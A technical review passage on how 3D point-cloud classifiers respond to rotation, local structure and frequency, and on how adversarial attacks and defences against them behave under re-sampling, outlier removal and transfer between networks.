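A region's contribution depends on which other regions are present. Suppose a mug has only two regions, the body and the handle:

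| Regions present | Log-odds of "mug" |
|---|---|
| none | −3 |
| body | 1 |
| handle | −1 |
| both | 4 |

If the body comes first, it adds 4 and the handle then adds 3. If the handle comes first, it adds 2 and the body then adds 5. The Shapley value, a method from game theory for sharing out a reward, averages each part's contribution over all possible orders. This gives the body 4.5 and the handle 2.5, which add up to the full rise of 7. With 32 regions there are far too many orders to try, so Shen and colleagues use a random sample of them.

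To see how a network responds to rotation, they turn the cloud in many ways and calculate the contributions again each time. A region's sensitivity is

(largest contribution − smallest contribution) / (total size of all the regions' contributions)

If all 32 regions contributed equally, each would contribute about 0.03 of the total. A sensitivity of 0.16 therefore means that a region's contribution varies by about five times the average contribution.

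The rotations go up to 45° about each axis. Shen and colleagues also shift the cloud by up to 0.5 along each axis and scale it to between half and double its size. For local structure, they use the variances of a region's points along its three main directions, λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ λ₃:

- linearity, (λ₁ − λ₂) / λ₁, which is high for edges
- planarity, (λ₂ − λ₃) / λ₁, which is high for flat surfaces
- scattering, λ₃ / λ₁, which is high for solid lumps, or "masses"

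They raise and lower each of these by moving the points, but no point may move more than 0.03.

### Orientation, position and local structure

These are the average sensitivities on ModelNet10, a smaller companion to ModelNet40 with ten categories. PointConv computes its filters from the relative positions of neighbouring points. GCNN is a version of DGCNN that keeps the same neighbours throughout.

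| Network | Rotation | Shift | Scale | Edges | Surfaces | Masses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 0.159 | 0.110 | 0.024 | 0.007 | 0.010 | 0.009 |
| PointNet++ | 0.171 | 0.004 | 0.054 | 0.018 | 0.026 | 0.029 |
| PointConv | 0.145 | 0.0002 | 0.027 | 0.010 | 0.015 | 0.017 |
| DGCNN | 0.174 | 0.048 | 0.020 | 0.016 | 0.022 | 0.023 |
| GCNN | 0.174 | 0.050 | 0.020 | 0.017 | 0.022 | 0.023 |
| GCNN, adversarially trained | 0.034 | 0.007 | 0.020 | 0.022 | 0.027 | 0.029 |

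Rotation affects these networks much more than changes to local structure do, partly because it moves the points farther. A 45° rotation moves a point at the edge of the unit sphere by 0.77, about 25 times the limit for the local changes. The figures therefore don't show that a network responds more to orientation than to local structure when the points move equally far, although Shen and colleagues call rotation the "Achilles' heel" of these networks.

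Rotations and shifts are easier to compare, because both can move points far. PointNet++ and PointConv respond strongly to rotation but hardly at all to shifts, since they mostly use relative positions. Comparing networks on the same cue is also fair. PointNet is the least sensitive to all three kinds of local structure, as expected for a network that processes each point separately.

The sensitivities describe each region's contribution, which can change without changing the label. When an object turns, for example, one region's contribution can fall while its neighbour's rises. Rotation can also change labels, as it did in the hole-counting test by Turkeš and colleagues.

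Much of the sensitivity to rotation comes from the training data. Shen and colleagues trained the standard networks on randomly shifted and scaled objects but not on rotated ones, so orientation was a reliable clue to the class. Adding random rotations about any axis to the training data cut PointNet's rotation sensitivity from 0.155 to 0.057 and DGCNN's from 0.173 to 0.052. Versions designed to ignore rotation were even less sensitive, at 0.010 for DGCNN and 0.002 for PointNet++.

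The last row of the table shows GCNN after training on the rotations and shifts that raised its loss the most. This is adversarial training in which the attacker moves the whole object instead of individual points. Rotation sensitivity fell from 0.174 to 0.034, while sensitivity to local structure rose by about a quarter. On ShapeNet Part, sensitivity to local structure nearly doubled, from 0.013–0.016 to 0.024–0.028. So the network used local shape more when orientation and position became unreliable. Its accuracy on ModelNet10 fell from 95.1% to 91.0%.

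### How many regions work together

A loop or cavity is a property of many points at once, so a network that relies on one has to combine information from all the regions it runs through. Shen and colleagues measured how networks combine regions using interactions. Let v(S) be the log-odds when only the regions in S are present. The interaction of order m between regions i and j is the average of

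v(S with i and j) − v(S with i) − v(S with j) + v(S)

over random sets S of m other regions. In the mug example, the interaction of order 0 between the body and the handle is 4 − 1 + 1 − 3 = 1. The two together add 7 to the log-odds, which is 1 more than the 4 and 2 that they add alone.

In the standard networks, almost all the strong interactions were of very low order, meaning that two regions affected each other's contributions mainly when few other regions were present. Shen and colleagues conclude that most of these networks encode little large-scale structure. The adversarially trained GCNN also had strong interactions of very high order.

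This counts against reliance on large loops. Suppose a network responds only to a complete ring, such as the opening framed by a chair's legs, seat and crossbar, and the ring runs through 10 of the 32 regions. Two regions on the ring then interact only if the other eight are present. If 15 other regions are present at random, they include all eight about once in 900 cases. If 28 are present, they include all eight about half the time. Such a network would therefore have strong interactions only at high orders, where the standard networks had weak ones.

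The argument is much weaker for small loops. If a mug's handle takes up only three regions, any two of them need just one more to complete the loop, and three other regions chosen at random include it 10% of the time. A loop that fits inside a single region needs no interaction between regions.

The measurement could miss the effect of even a large loop. Shen and colleagues average the interactions over all pairs of regions before taking the absolute value, so positive and negative interactions cancel out. Averaging also dilutes the effect of a ring, because only 45 of the 496 pairs lie entirely on a ring of ten regions.

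Another problem is how Shen and colleagues remove regions. Some of the networks require a minimum number of points, so they move the points of a missing region to the centre of the cloud instead of deleting them. For an interaction of order 2, about 900 or more of the 1,024 points end up at the centre. The training data contained nothing like this. Zheng and colleagues found that moving points to the centre was a good substitute for deleting them, but they moved only 100 points.

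When trained on ShapeNet Part, the adversarially trained GCNN confidently labelled a cloud with every point at the centre as a knife, although such a cloud should carry no information about the class. It did so again in all five repeats with different starting parameters. Some of the low-order interactions may therefore be responses to the points piled at the centre.

Moving points to the centre also changes the topology directly. On a hollow sphere of radius 1, masking one region opens a gap of radius 0.35 and moves its points to the middle of the cavity. The cavity then lasts only from a radius of about 0.35 to 0.5, instead of from about 0.2 to 1. Masking a region anywhere on the sphere would ruin this cue. An experiment on topology would need to leave the centre empty and remove some regions that break a loop and others of equal size that don't.

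### Rough shape and fine detail

Other researchers separate a cloud's rough shape from its fine detail, in the way that audio software separates bass from treble. Liu, Hu and Li (2022), in *Point Cloud Attacks in Graph Spectral Domain*, link each point to its 10 nearest neighbours and form the matrix L = D − A. A records which points are linked, and D records how many links each point has. The eigenvectors of L are 1,024 patterns of values over the points. The eigenvalue of a pattern u (scaled to length 1) is

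λ = Σ (uᵢ − uⱼ)², summed over all linked pairs

and serves as its frequency. In a low-frequency pattern, neighbouring points have nearly the same value. In a high-frequency pattern, they differ sharply.

The cloud's x, y and z coordinates are each a weighted sum of these patterns. Raising a whole tabletop changes only the weight of the lowest frequency, whose pattern has the same value at every point. Moving the tabletop's points up and down in a checkerboard changes mainly the weights of the high frequencies. On ModelNet40, the lowest 100 frequencies hold almost 75% of a cloud's energy (the sum of its squared weights), and the lowest 400 hold almost 90%. An airplane rebuilt from the lowest 100 frequencies keeps its rough shape but loses details such as its engines.

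Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Boosting 3D Adversarial Attacks with Attacking On Frequency*, tested whether the rough shape is enough for classification. They used a similar graph and measured accuracy on clouds rebuilt from only the lowest frequencies:

| Network | Lowest 50 | Lowest 100 | Lowest 200 | All 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 92.9% | 96.5% | 98.0% | 99.8% |
| PointNet++ | 82.9% | 89.4% | 92.2% | 99.8% |
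| DGCNN | 76.3% | 88.5% | 92.0% | 100% |
| PointConv | 84.2% | 93.7% | 95.7% | 99.8% |

PointNet loses the least accuracy, which fits its low sensitivity to local structure. The objects come from the training set, and the networks already classified them almost perfectly, so accuracy on new objects could fall further. Still, most of the labels evidently don't depend on fine detail.

Attackers might therefore need to use the low frequencies, as AOF, the attack in the same paper, does. It optimises only the part of the perturbation in the lowest 100 frequencies, and its objective also rewards fooling the network with the low-frequency part of the cloud alone. With a budget of 0.18, its success rate was between 96.7% and 99.9% on the four networks.

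But attackers can also succeed by changing mostly high frequencies. GSDA++, the attack by Liu, Hu and Li, adjusts the weights of the frequencies and penalises changes to the lowest 400. It succeeded on every shape in targeted tests against PointNet, PointNet++, DGCNN, Point Transformer and PointMLP. Its L2 change on PointNet was 0.15, half that of the attack by Xiang and colleagues. A change of 0.15 spread evenly is a shift of about 0.005 per point.

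So a network can classify a cloud correctly from its rough shape and still change the label when little besides the detail changes. Neither attack's success shows which frequencies the network normally relies on. But AOF's changes transfer better to other networks. Of the clouds it computed on PointNet, 57% also fooled PointNet++, compared with 5% for the attack by Xiang and colleagues. This suggests that networks' responses to rough shape are more alike than their responses to detail.

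Low frequencies carry information about topology as well as geometry. If points lie evenly around a circle and each is linked to its nearest neighbours, the circle's coordinates consist entirely of the two lowest frequencies above zero. A cloud rebuilt from 100 frequencies therefore tends to keep its large loops, so a network could classify such clouds accurately while relying on those loops. GSDA++ is more informative because it succeeds every time while probably leaving large openings intact, though it could change many loops at the scale of the spacing between points.

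Liu, Hu and Li also tried to make networks depend on the rough shape. They trained three networks on a mixture of normal clouds and clouds rebuilt from low frequencies, and removed the higher frequencies from every attacked cloud before classifying it. The success rate of GSDA++ fell from 100% to between 9% and 13%, with almost no loss of accuracy on clean objects. GeoA3, which does not target particular frequencies, still succeeded 65% to 71% of the time. Removing the higher frequencies also removes most of what GSDA++ changes, so the result doesn't show how much the training altered the cues the networks use.

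### Transformers and pretrained networks

The five networks in the 2021 study date from 2016 to 2019. *Hierarchical Abstraction Enables Human-Like 3D Object Recognition in Deep Learning Models* (Fu, Kellman and Lu, 2025) compared DGCNN with Point Transformer and with human viewers on 70 objects from ten ModelNet40 categories. The viewers watched each point cloud rotate for three seconds and then chose one of the ten category names.

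In one test, Fu and colleagues deleted points at random. With 20% of the points left, DGCNN's accuracy was 48.6%, while Point Transformer's was 87.1% and the viewers' was 86.4%. The remaining 205 or so points would be roughly 0.14 apart on a surface of area 4, which is too sparse to trace a narrow opening. Point Transformer therefore doesn't need narrow openings to recognise most of these objects.

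Fu and colleagues then removed parts of Point Transformer to find the source of its advantage. Removing attention or position encoding made it slightly worse, while removing downsampling, the step that repeatedly merges nearby points into fewer, coarser ones, sharply reduced accuracy on sparse clouds. They take this as evidence that downsampling helps the network use global shape. But downsampling also makes the network less dependent on point spacing, which could explain the result just as well.

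Another test disrupted the local surface but kept the overall shape. Fu and colleagues rebuilt each object from small cubes, which turned curved surfaces into flat faces and right-angled steps, and then sampled new points from the cubes' surfaces. With cubes 0.1 wide, DGCNN classified 67 of the 70 objects correctly (95.7%), while viewers were right 84.3% of the time. With cubes 0.2 wide, it classified 52 correctly (74.3%). Point Transformer's accuracy declined more gradually.

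DGCNN therefore doesn't need smooth local curvature to recognise these objects, even though it builds its features from small neighbourhoods. It probably doesn't need narrow openings either, because if the clouds had their usual scale, cubes 0.1 wide would fill most gaps of 0.05, such as the slot between two chair slats. Larger openings would mostly have survived, though, and Fu and colleagues did not measure topology.

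Turning objects upside down lowered accuracy for both the viewers and the networks. The viewers handled the inverted objects best, followed by Point Transformer and then DGCNN. Point Transformer is the newer design, but orientation still affected its accuracy.

Pretrained transformers also receive information about an object's orientation. *A Survey on Deep Learning Architectures for Point Cloud Classification and Segmentation* (2026) describes a common design that cuts a cloud into patches and centres each one, which removes its position. The network then restores the position by encoding the coordinates of the patch's centre. Rotating the object changes both the contents of the patches and these coordinates.

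Pretraining on unlabelled scans can make simple geometric cues more dominant. In *Sonata*, Wu, DeTone and colleagues (2025) studied networks that label every point in a room. When they froze the pretrained networks and trained only a linear layer on top, earlier pretraining methods reached at most 21.8% on the standard measure of overlap with the correct labels, compared with 77.6% for a network trained from scratch with labels. They also compared the features of a point on a sofa's arm with those of the rest of the room. One earlier network gave similar features to surfaces facing the same way, and another to points at the same height. Wu and colleagues call this reliance on simple cues the "geometric shortcut".

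The paper's own method, Sonata, makes position harder to exploit, for example by adding extra noise to the coordinates of hidden points, and reached 72.5%. Removing the decoder, the part of the network that restores full resolution, gave the largest single gain, from 20.7% to 60.4%. This hides fine positions but also increases the number of features per point from 96 to 512, so hiding positions may not account for the whole gain. The results are for rooms, where height is a strong clue to whether a point belongs to the floor or a table, and may not carry over to single objects.

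*What Remains and What Is Missing?* (2026) reports that existing methods break down when small cubes of points are missing from a cloud, even though this closely resembles a common pretraining task, in which the network fills in hidden patches. Accuracy alone doesn't reveal which cue the network lost. *Cut a Wall, See a Wall* (2026) more usefully examines what a network outputs instead of the correct label in construction scenes, and which evidence drives that output.

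### Do attacks exploit the same cues?

The regions that attackers change overlap with those that are sensitive to rotation. Shen and colleagues found that the most rotation-sensitive regions usually lie on edges and corners. *InfoCons* reports that the points with the largest attack gradients also tend to cluster at corners, even in networks with very different designs.

The overlap doesn't show that attacks work by exploiting orientation. Shen and colleagues also report that regions with large contributions tend to be sensitive to rotation, with correlations between 0.60 and 0.83 on ModelNet10. This is partly because they don't divide a region's sensitivity by its contribution, and a large contribution has more room to vary. Corners may simply have a large effect on the label, which would make them both sensitive to rotation and useful to an attacker.

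The size of the changes is also evidence against a direct link. Turning an object by 1° moves a point that is 0.5 from the axis by about 0.009, roughly the average shift in the attack by Xiang and colleagues. GSDA++ moves points about as far as a half-degree turn does. Turns this small would hardly ever change the predicted label, so the attacks must depend on moving different points in different directions.

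Shen and colleagues did not test their adversarially trained network against attacks that move individual points. Doing so would directly test whether reliance on orientation makes such attacks easier. One could train the same network with and without random rotations, attack both versions with the same method, and compare the smallest shifts that fool them. If it took much larger shifts to fool the version trained on rotations, reliance on orientation would probably be part of the reason these attacks work. If the shifts were about the same, the network's weaknesses to rotation and to point shifts would be largely separate.

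## What survives re-sampling, cleaning and transfer to other networks

An attack can change the surface that the points trace, or it can rearrange the points on that surface. One way to tell which it did is to disturb the attacked cloud and classify it again. Suppose an attacker slides the points of a tabletop around until PointNet labels the table a bed. Rebuilding the tabletop from those points and sampling 1,024 new ones removes the clusters and bare patches that the attack created. If the label returns to "table", PointNet was responding to the arrangement of the points. If it stays "bed", the rebuilt surface is enough to mislead PointNet.

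Re-sampling can help show whether a change in topology caused an error, because a new sample keeps the surface's large handles and cavities but not the small gaps between particular points. If the error disappears after re-sampling even though the rebuilt surface has the same broken handle, the break wasn't enough to cause the error.

If an attack fails after the surface is rebuilt, the error may have depended on small bumps that the rebuilding smoothed away. An attack that stops just past the boundary between two classes may also fail after almost any disturbance, whatever the attack changed.

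### Removing the most isolated points

The mildest disturbance is to delete a few points that lie unusually far from their neighbours. Wen and colleagues did this to clouds from several targeted attacks on PointNet, including GeoA3, their own attack, which limits changes in curvature. They also included the attack by Tsai, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Adversarial Objects against Deep Learning Models*, which penalises points that stray from their neighbours. These are the success rates after deleting different shares of the points:

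| Attack | None deleted | 1% | 5% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiang and colleagues | 100% | 1.4% | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| Tsai and colleagues | 100% | 23.8% | 14.5% | 8.1% |
| GeoA3 | 100% | 83.5% | 52.6% | 11.7% |

One per cent of a cloud is about ten points. The attack by Xiang and colleagues moves points all over the object, but nearly all of its success depends on those ten. (A failure here means that PointNet no longer gave the attacker's chosen label. It may still have given another wrong one.)

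Low confidence explains little of this. When Wen and colleagues gave the older attack their own loss, which stays active after the label has changed, its success rate after 1% of the points were deleted rose only from 1.4% to 3.2%. GeoA3's Hausdorff term, which penalizes outliers, made a much bigger difference. Without it, GeoA3 succeeded only 24.5% of the time after the same deletion.

An isolated point is both oddly positioned and an extra connected component, so deleting it undoes a geometric change and a topological one together. Re-sampling the surface is a better way to tell which change affected the classifier.

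### Sampling the same surface again

Tsai and colleagues attacked PointNet++ with 20 shapes from each of six classes. They turned each attacked cloud into a closed mesh with screened Poisson reconstruction, a standard surface-fitting method, and deleted small detached pieces. They then sampled 10,000 points from the mesh in two ways. "Closest" sampling picks the places on the mesh nearest to the attacked points, so it roughly copies their arrangement. "Random" sampling scatters points over the mesh regardless of where the attacked points were. For each shape, they classified 16 random subsets of 1,024 points.

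These are the success rates, averaged over the six classes:

| Attacker's goal | Attacked cloud | Mesh, closest sampling | Mesh, random sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any wrong label | 99.9% | 95.3% | 50.2% |
| The network's second choice | 97.2% | 92.1% | 46.8% |
| A randomly chosen label | 71.7% | 60.8% | 6.8% |

The last two columns are for the same meshes, with the same bumps, handles and cavities. Only the positions of the sampled points differ, yet random sampling removed almost 90% of the remaining successes for randomly chosen labels. So a handle or cavity in the surface cannot explain most of these errors on its own. Changing the positions does alter the spacing of the points and the small loops between neighbouring points. Tsai and colleagues suggest that the attack relies on points in particular regions or on uneven spacing.

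In the first two columns, the attack lost little of its success even though the reconstruction closed gaps in the surface and removed small detached pieces. PointNet++ therefore made most of these mistakes without the extra pieces, though closest sampling could still reproduce bare patches in the cloud.

The attack's success varied widely between classes. When any wrong label counted as a success, the attack survived random sampling for 92.5% of bottles and 89.4% of airplanes, but only 18.1% of cars and 15.6% of monitors. For bottles and airplanes, the rebuilt surface was usually enough to fool PointNet++.

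Some of those errors may come from the reconstruction itself, which could blur a thin wing. Tsai and colleagues used only shapes that they could rebuild correctly from the clean points, but they don't report how PointNet++ labels the clean rebuilt shapes. The results for randomly chosen labels are more reliable evidence of the attack's effect, because a blurred airplane would rarely get the one label that the attacker wanted. Airplanes still got it 27.8% of the time after random sampling, far more than the 3% or so expected by chance. Bottles never did, although the attack could deform them enough for PointNet++ to give them the second most likely label.

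Wen and colleagues ran a similar test on their extension of GeoA3, which tries to deform the surface itself. They attacked every ModelNet40 test shape that the networks classified correctly, using 10,000 points per shape and random target labels. Then they rebuilt the surfaces with a neural network called Points2Surf and sampled them evenly:

| Network | Extension of GeoA3 | Attack by Tsai and colleagues |
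|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 19.7% | 14.8% |
| PointNet++ | 11.2% | 6.2% |
| DGCNN | 8.2% | 4.2% |

The comparison leaves out the success rates before reconstruction, so the size of the loss is uncertain. The loss was probably large, since GeoA3 succeeded every time against PointNet on clouds from ten classes. The 6.2% for PointNet++ is close to the 6.8% that Tsai and colleagues got for random labels with a different reconstruction method and fewer classes.

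So even an attack designed to deform the surface mostly fails after re-sampling. The networks still misclassify a minority of the deformed surfaces, and these rates may understate how many, because they count an attack as failed when the network assigns a wrong label other than the one the attacker chose.

### Printed objects

Printing a shape in 3D and scanning it is a stricter test, since the scanner collects a new set of points. Wen and colleagues printed and scanned 15 of their deformed shapes, and 11 still fooled PointNet. But they chose all 15 from the minority that had already survived re-sampling. If the 15 were typical of that group, about 14% of the attacked shapes would survive both re-sampling and printing.

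Tsai and colleagues printed ten objects, and seven still fooled PointNet++ after scanning. They do not explain how they chose the ten. The failures were mostly complex objects, where the scanner missed many points. The scanner also had trouble with the insides of bowls and cups. For the seven that worked, samples from the scans still fooled the network about 80% of the time after outlier removal.

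The printed objects show that a deformed surface can be enough to cause an error. It is unclear whether the errors came from the surface's shape or its topology, because neither group compared the handles of the printed objects with those of the originals. The comparison would be easy for the meshes of Tsai and colleagues, because the number of handles in a closed mesh can be calculated from its Euler characteristic. If the printed objects that fooled PointNet++ had the same number of handles as the originals, a change in handles couldn't have caused the errors.

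### Defences that clean the cloud or retrain the network

Defenders alter point clouds to recover the correct label, but their results also give some idea of what an attack depends on.

*Outlier removal* measures each point's average distance to its nearest neighbours, often just two. It deletes points whose distance is well above the cloud's average, for example by more than 1.1 standard deviations. It usually keeps points that an attack has only moved along the surface.

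*Upsampling* adds points. DUP-Net removes outliers, then uses a network to fill in the surface with new points. This can even out the spacing but cannot restore a missing part.

*Diffusion-based purification* adds a little random noise to the cloud in several steps. A network trained to clean noisy clouds then removes the noise and, ideally, the attacker's shifts.

In *adversarial training*, the defender adds attacked clouds with their correct labels to the training data, so that the network learns to classify them. The defender does not modify the input cloud.

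Huang, Li and colleagues compared these defences in *3D-ANC* (November 2025). One of their tests used SI-Adv, the shape-invariant attack that slides points along the surface, against DGCNN on ModelNet40. Without a defence, DGCNN classified 2.5% of the attacked clouds correctly. Outlier removal raised this to 6.2%, DUP-Net to 8.1% and diffusion to 13.5%. Adversarial training raised it only to 3.7%, but its training examples came from a simpler gradient attack.

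PointCutMix did best, with 41.9%. It trains the network on mixtures in which some of one object's points replace some of another's, rather than on adversarial examples. These mixtures can have gaps and pieces that neither object has, so they might discourage a network from relying on topology. They might equally discourage it from relying on exact spacing, and the result doesn't distinguish between these two effects.

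The defence 3D-ANC fixes the class directions in the last layer as far apart as possible. In the paper that proposes it, 3D-ANC reached 28.4% against SI-Adv, although it did better than PointCutMix on average over four attacks that try to preserve the shape.

The poor result for outlier removal makes sense, since SI-Adv creates few outliers. Diffusion worked much better against GeoA3, which lets points leave the surface, raising DGCNN's accuracy from 4.8% to 61.4%. Huang, Li and colleagues used only five steps of noise, which may not have moved the points enough to break up SI-Adv's arrangement of them. Diffusion's poor result against SI-Adv therefore doesn't prove that the attack creates a misleading surface.

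### Whether the attacker knew about the defence

In the tests of all three cleaning methods, the attacker knew the classifier but did not plan for the cleaning. Huang, Li and colleagues report no attack that included the cleaning step in its search. The accuracies they report could therefore fall further against an attacker who expected the defence.

It is less clear whether the attacker had access to the retrained networks. PointNet's accuracy against SI-Adv was 4.6% with adversarial training and 18.7% for the ordinary network. This suggests that the attacker had access to the adversarially trained network, because clouds computed on the ordinary network would probably fool that network more often than the retrained one. The same may be true for PointCutMix, but the paper doesn't specify this.

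An attack designed with outlier removal in mind can survive it. Tsai and colleagues designed theirs to keep points near their neighbours and to use a different random subset of points at every step. When they tried 30 settings of outlier removal on closest samples from their meshes, the attack still produced a wrong label more than 98% of the time at every setting.

### Two defences from 2026

*PWAVEP* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) looks for the attacker's changes in the cloud's fine detail. It links each point to its 20 nearest neighbours and splits the coordinates into graph wavelets. These resemble the frequency patterns in the previous section, but each is concentrated in one neighbourhood, so a defender can smooth one spot without changing the whole cloud.

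PWAVEP scores each point by how strongly the fine detail around it affects the network's prediction and how unusual its distance to its neighbours is. It deletes the highest-scoring 1% of points and removes the most influential band of fine detail from the next 9%. Against SI-Adv, this raised DGCNN's accuracy on ModelNet40 from 0.2% to 74.5%. Accuracy on clean clouds fell by about one percentage point.

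A plain filter that drops all the high frequencies did slightly better in this test (75.7%). Such a filter should leave large handles mostly unchanged, so most of these errors evidently didn't require the attacker to break one. The filter changes both point spacing and small loops, so changes in topology at the smallest scales could still explain the errors.

The filter restored fewer labels for HiT-ADV, which moves neighbouring points together, and DGCNN's accuracy on that attack was 63.2%. A smooth deformation should survive smoothing better, but HiT-ADV is also normally set to reach a much larger logit margin than other attacks, which would make it harder to undo even if the deformation were not smooth.

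*APC* introduces a small network that predicts a counter-shift for each point and adds it to the attacked cloud. It learns from pairs of clean and attacked clouds. The training pairs came from three attacks, which didn't include SI-Adv, but the tests covered eleven:

| Network | No defence, average accuracy | APC, average accuracy | Loss of accuracy on clean clouds |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 6.0% | 84.7% | 1.0 points |
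| PointNet++ | 41.4% | 84.9% | 1.3 points |
| DGCNN | 14.6% | 83.4% | 2.7 points |

When trained only with attacks on PointNet, APC still gave PointNet++ an average accuracy of 83.1% and DGCNN 81.5% against attacks on those networks. The distortions must therefore be similar enough for one correction to work on all three. APC worked less well on PointNet when trained with DGCNN, giving an accuracy of 77.2%, compared with 80.6% for an older defence that rebuilds the surface.

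The same experiments include a very simple defence that deletes points at random. It raised DGCNN's accuracy against SI-Adv from 0.9% to 48.8%. Deleting points cannot fill a hole that the attacker opened, and it often makes the hole wider. For the clouds that got their correct label back, a newly opened hole is therefore an unlikely cause. (Deletion could reopen a narrow slot that the attacker had closed.)

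Neither 2026 paper tests its defence against an attacker who plans for it. The attacks in *APC* and in Li, Wang and colleagues' paper are white-box, but the attacker has full access only to the classifier, not to the cleaning step.

### Why the same defence gets such different results

The three comparisons of defences all include SI-Adv against DGCNN on ModelNet40. These are the accuracies:

| Defence | Huang, Li and colleagues | Li, Wang and colleagues | *APC* |
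|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5% | 0.2% | 0.9% |
| Outlier removal | 6.2% | 61.8% | 74.9% |
| DUP-Net | 8.1% | – | 42.2% |
| Diffusion (two different versions) | 13.5% | 75.7% | – |
| Adversarial training | 3.7% | – | 81.9% |
| The paper's own defence | 28.4% | 74.5% | 82.4% |

Without a defence, the attack works almost every time in all three papers. But outlier removal restores 6% of the labels in one paper and 75% in another. The number of points per shape may explain part of the difference, since Huang, Li and colleagues used 2,048 and the *APC* experiments used 1,024. The stopping rule could matter more, because an attack that stops at the first wrong label is easier to undo.

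The gap for adversarial training is even wider. This may be because one paper attacked the retrained network while the other reused clouds it had computed on the ordinary network, but the descriptions are unclear on this. Much of the accuracy loss behind DUP-Net's low figure in the last column came from the defence itself, which also cut DGCNN's accuracy on clean clouds from 90.1% to 54.2%.

With gaps this large, a single figure for one defence is weak evidence of how much of an attack's effect depends on the arrangement of points. Comparisons within one experiment are more reliable, especially the one between two ways of sampling the same mesh.

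### Transfer to other networks

A transfer test gives the unchanged adversarial cloud to a different network. If a cloud computed to fool PointNet also fools DGCNN, the two networks may respond to the same cue; otherwise, the attack probably exploited something specific to PointNet.

Early attacks hardly transferred to other networks. In *AdvPC*, Hamdi, Rojas and colleagues (2019) ran Xiang and colleagues' attack on PointNet with a budget of 0.18, then tested the resulting point clouds on DGCNN. DGCNN misclassified 6.8% of them, compared with 6.3% of shapes that had not been attacked.

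The AdvPC attack uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses a point cloud into a short list of numbers and rebuilds the cloud from them. The attacker tries to fool the classifier with both the attacked cloud and the rebuilt version, giving the rebuilt version a quarter of the weight. The autoencoder has learned to rebuild typical shapes and tends to lose small irregularities, so the attacker has to make changes that survive the rebuilding.

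Adversarial clouds that AdvPC made against PointNet fooled DGCNN 22.4% of the time. Those it made against DGCNN fooled PointNet 19.6% of the time and two versions of PointNet++ 46.0% and 64.4% of the time. Averaged over all pairs of different networks and a range of perturbation budgets, AdvPC's transfer rate was 24.9%, compared with 11.5% for the attack by Xiang and colleagues and 8.9% for the one by Tsai and colleagues. AdvPC's clouds also survived cleaning better. After deleting 10% of the points at random, they still fooled DGCNN 80.0% of the time, compared with 43.2% for the attack by Xiang and colleagues.

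Hamdi and colleagues found that an attacked toilet can come out of the autoencoder looking like a chair, so the attack had moved it towards another real shape. This kind of change may be what transfers to other networks, which fits the evidence from AOF, the low-frequency attack, that networks share a sensitivity to overall shape.

However, some of this transfer may come from a general sensitivity to disturbance. In an earlier version of their paper, Hamdi and colleagues shifted the points at random, with the same limit on the L2 norm as the attacks. At a limit of 1.8, or about 0.056 per point if spread evenly, random shifts cut DGCNN's accuracy to 46.2% and that of one version of PointNet++ to 6.2%. They did more damage to all four networks than any attack computed on another network. The attacks may not have used the full limit, so the comparison is rough. A better control would keep the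 length of every shift in the attack but give each one a random direction.

Pang and colleagues based their 2025 attack, CFG, on the idea that different networks share weaknesses. CFG estimates which features in a middle layer of the attacker's own network are critical, then adds a term to the objective that rewards damaging them. These features are values inside the network, not PointNet's critical points. If damaging them also fools other networks, those networks probably use similar features.

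Transfer alone is no evidence that networks rely on topology, because a middle-layer feature they share might respond to a wing, the height of a seat or a loop. Networks trained on the same upright ModelNet40 shapes could easily come to share geometric cues such as orientation and height. Comparing cuts that open a loop with equally large cuts that don't would also help identify what the shared features respond to, if one recorded how those features change.

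### The tests that Topo-ADV lacks

Nampoothiry and colleagues do not report testing Topo-ADV against a defence or checking whether its attacks transfer to another network. Both tests would help show whether its topological loss matters.

Removing outliers would be the quickest check. Topo-ADV's published distances suggest that it moves about a dozen points a long way and the rest very little. If deleting the ten most isolated points made PointNet label the airplane correctly again, the error would depend on those points, and the changes to the rest of the surface would not be enough to cause it.

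Re-sampling would test the claim about cavities more directly. If the attack had caused the "piano" label by altering a cavity or handle of the airplane itself, the network should still answer "piano" when given new points from the rebuilt surface. If it answered "airplane", the cause would be the old arrangement of points or detail that the reconstruction lost. Persistence diagrams from before and after the re-sampling would show whether the large cavities had stayed the same.

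The useful test of transfer compares Topo-ADV with and without its topological loss, moving the points equally far in both versions. If the clouds computed on PointNet with that loss fooled DGCNN more often than those computed without it, both networks would probably be sensitive to something the loss changes, though that could be size or spacing rather than topology.

All of these tests would need an attack that produces more confident errors. Topo-ADV stops increasing the wrong class's lead once it reaches 0.05 in the logits, so almost any disturbance, or a switch to another network, could undo the error whatever its cause.
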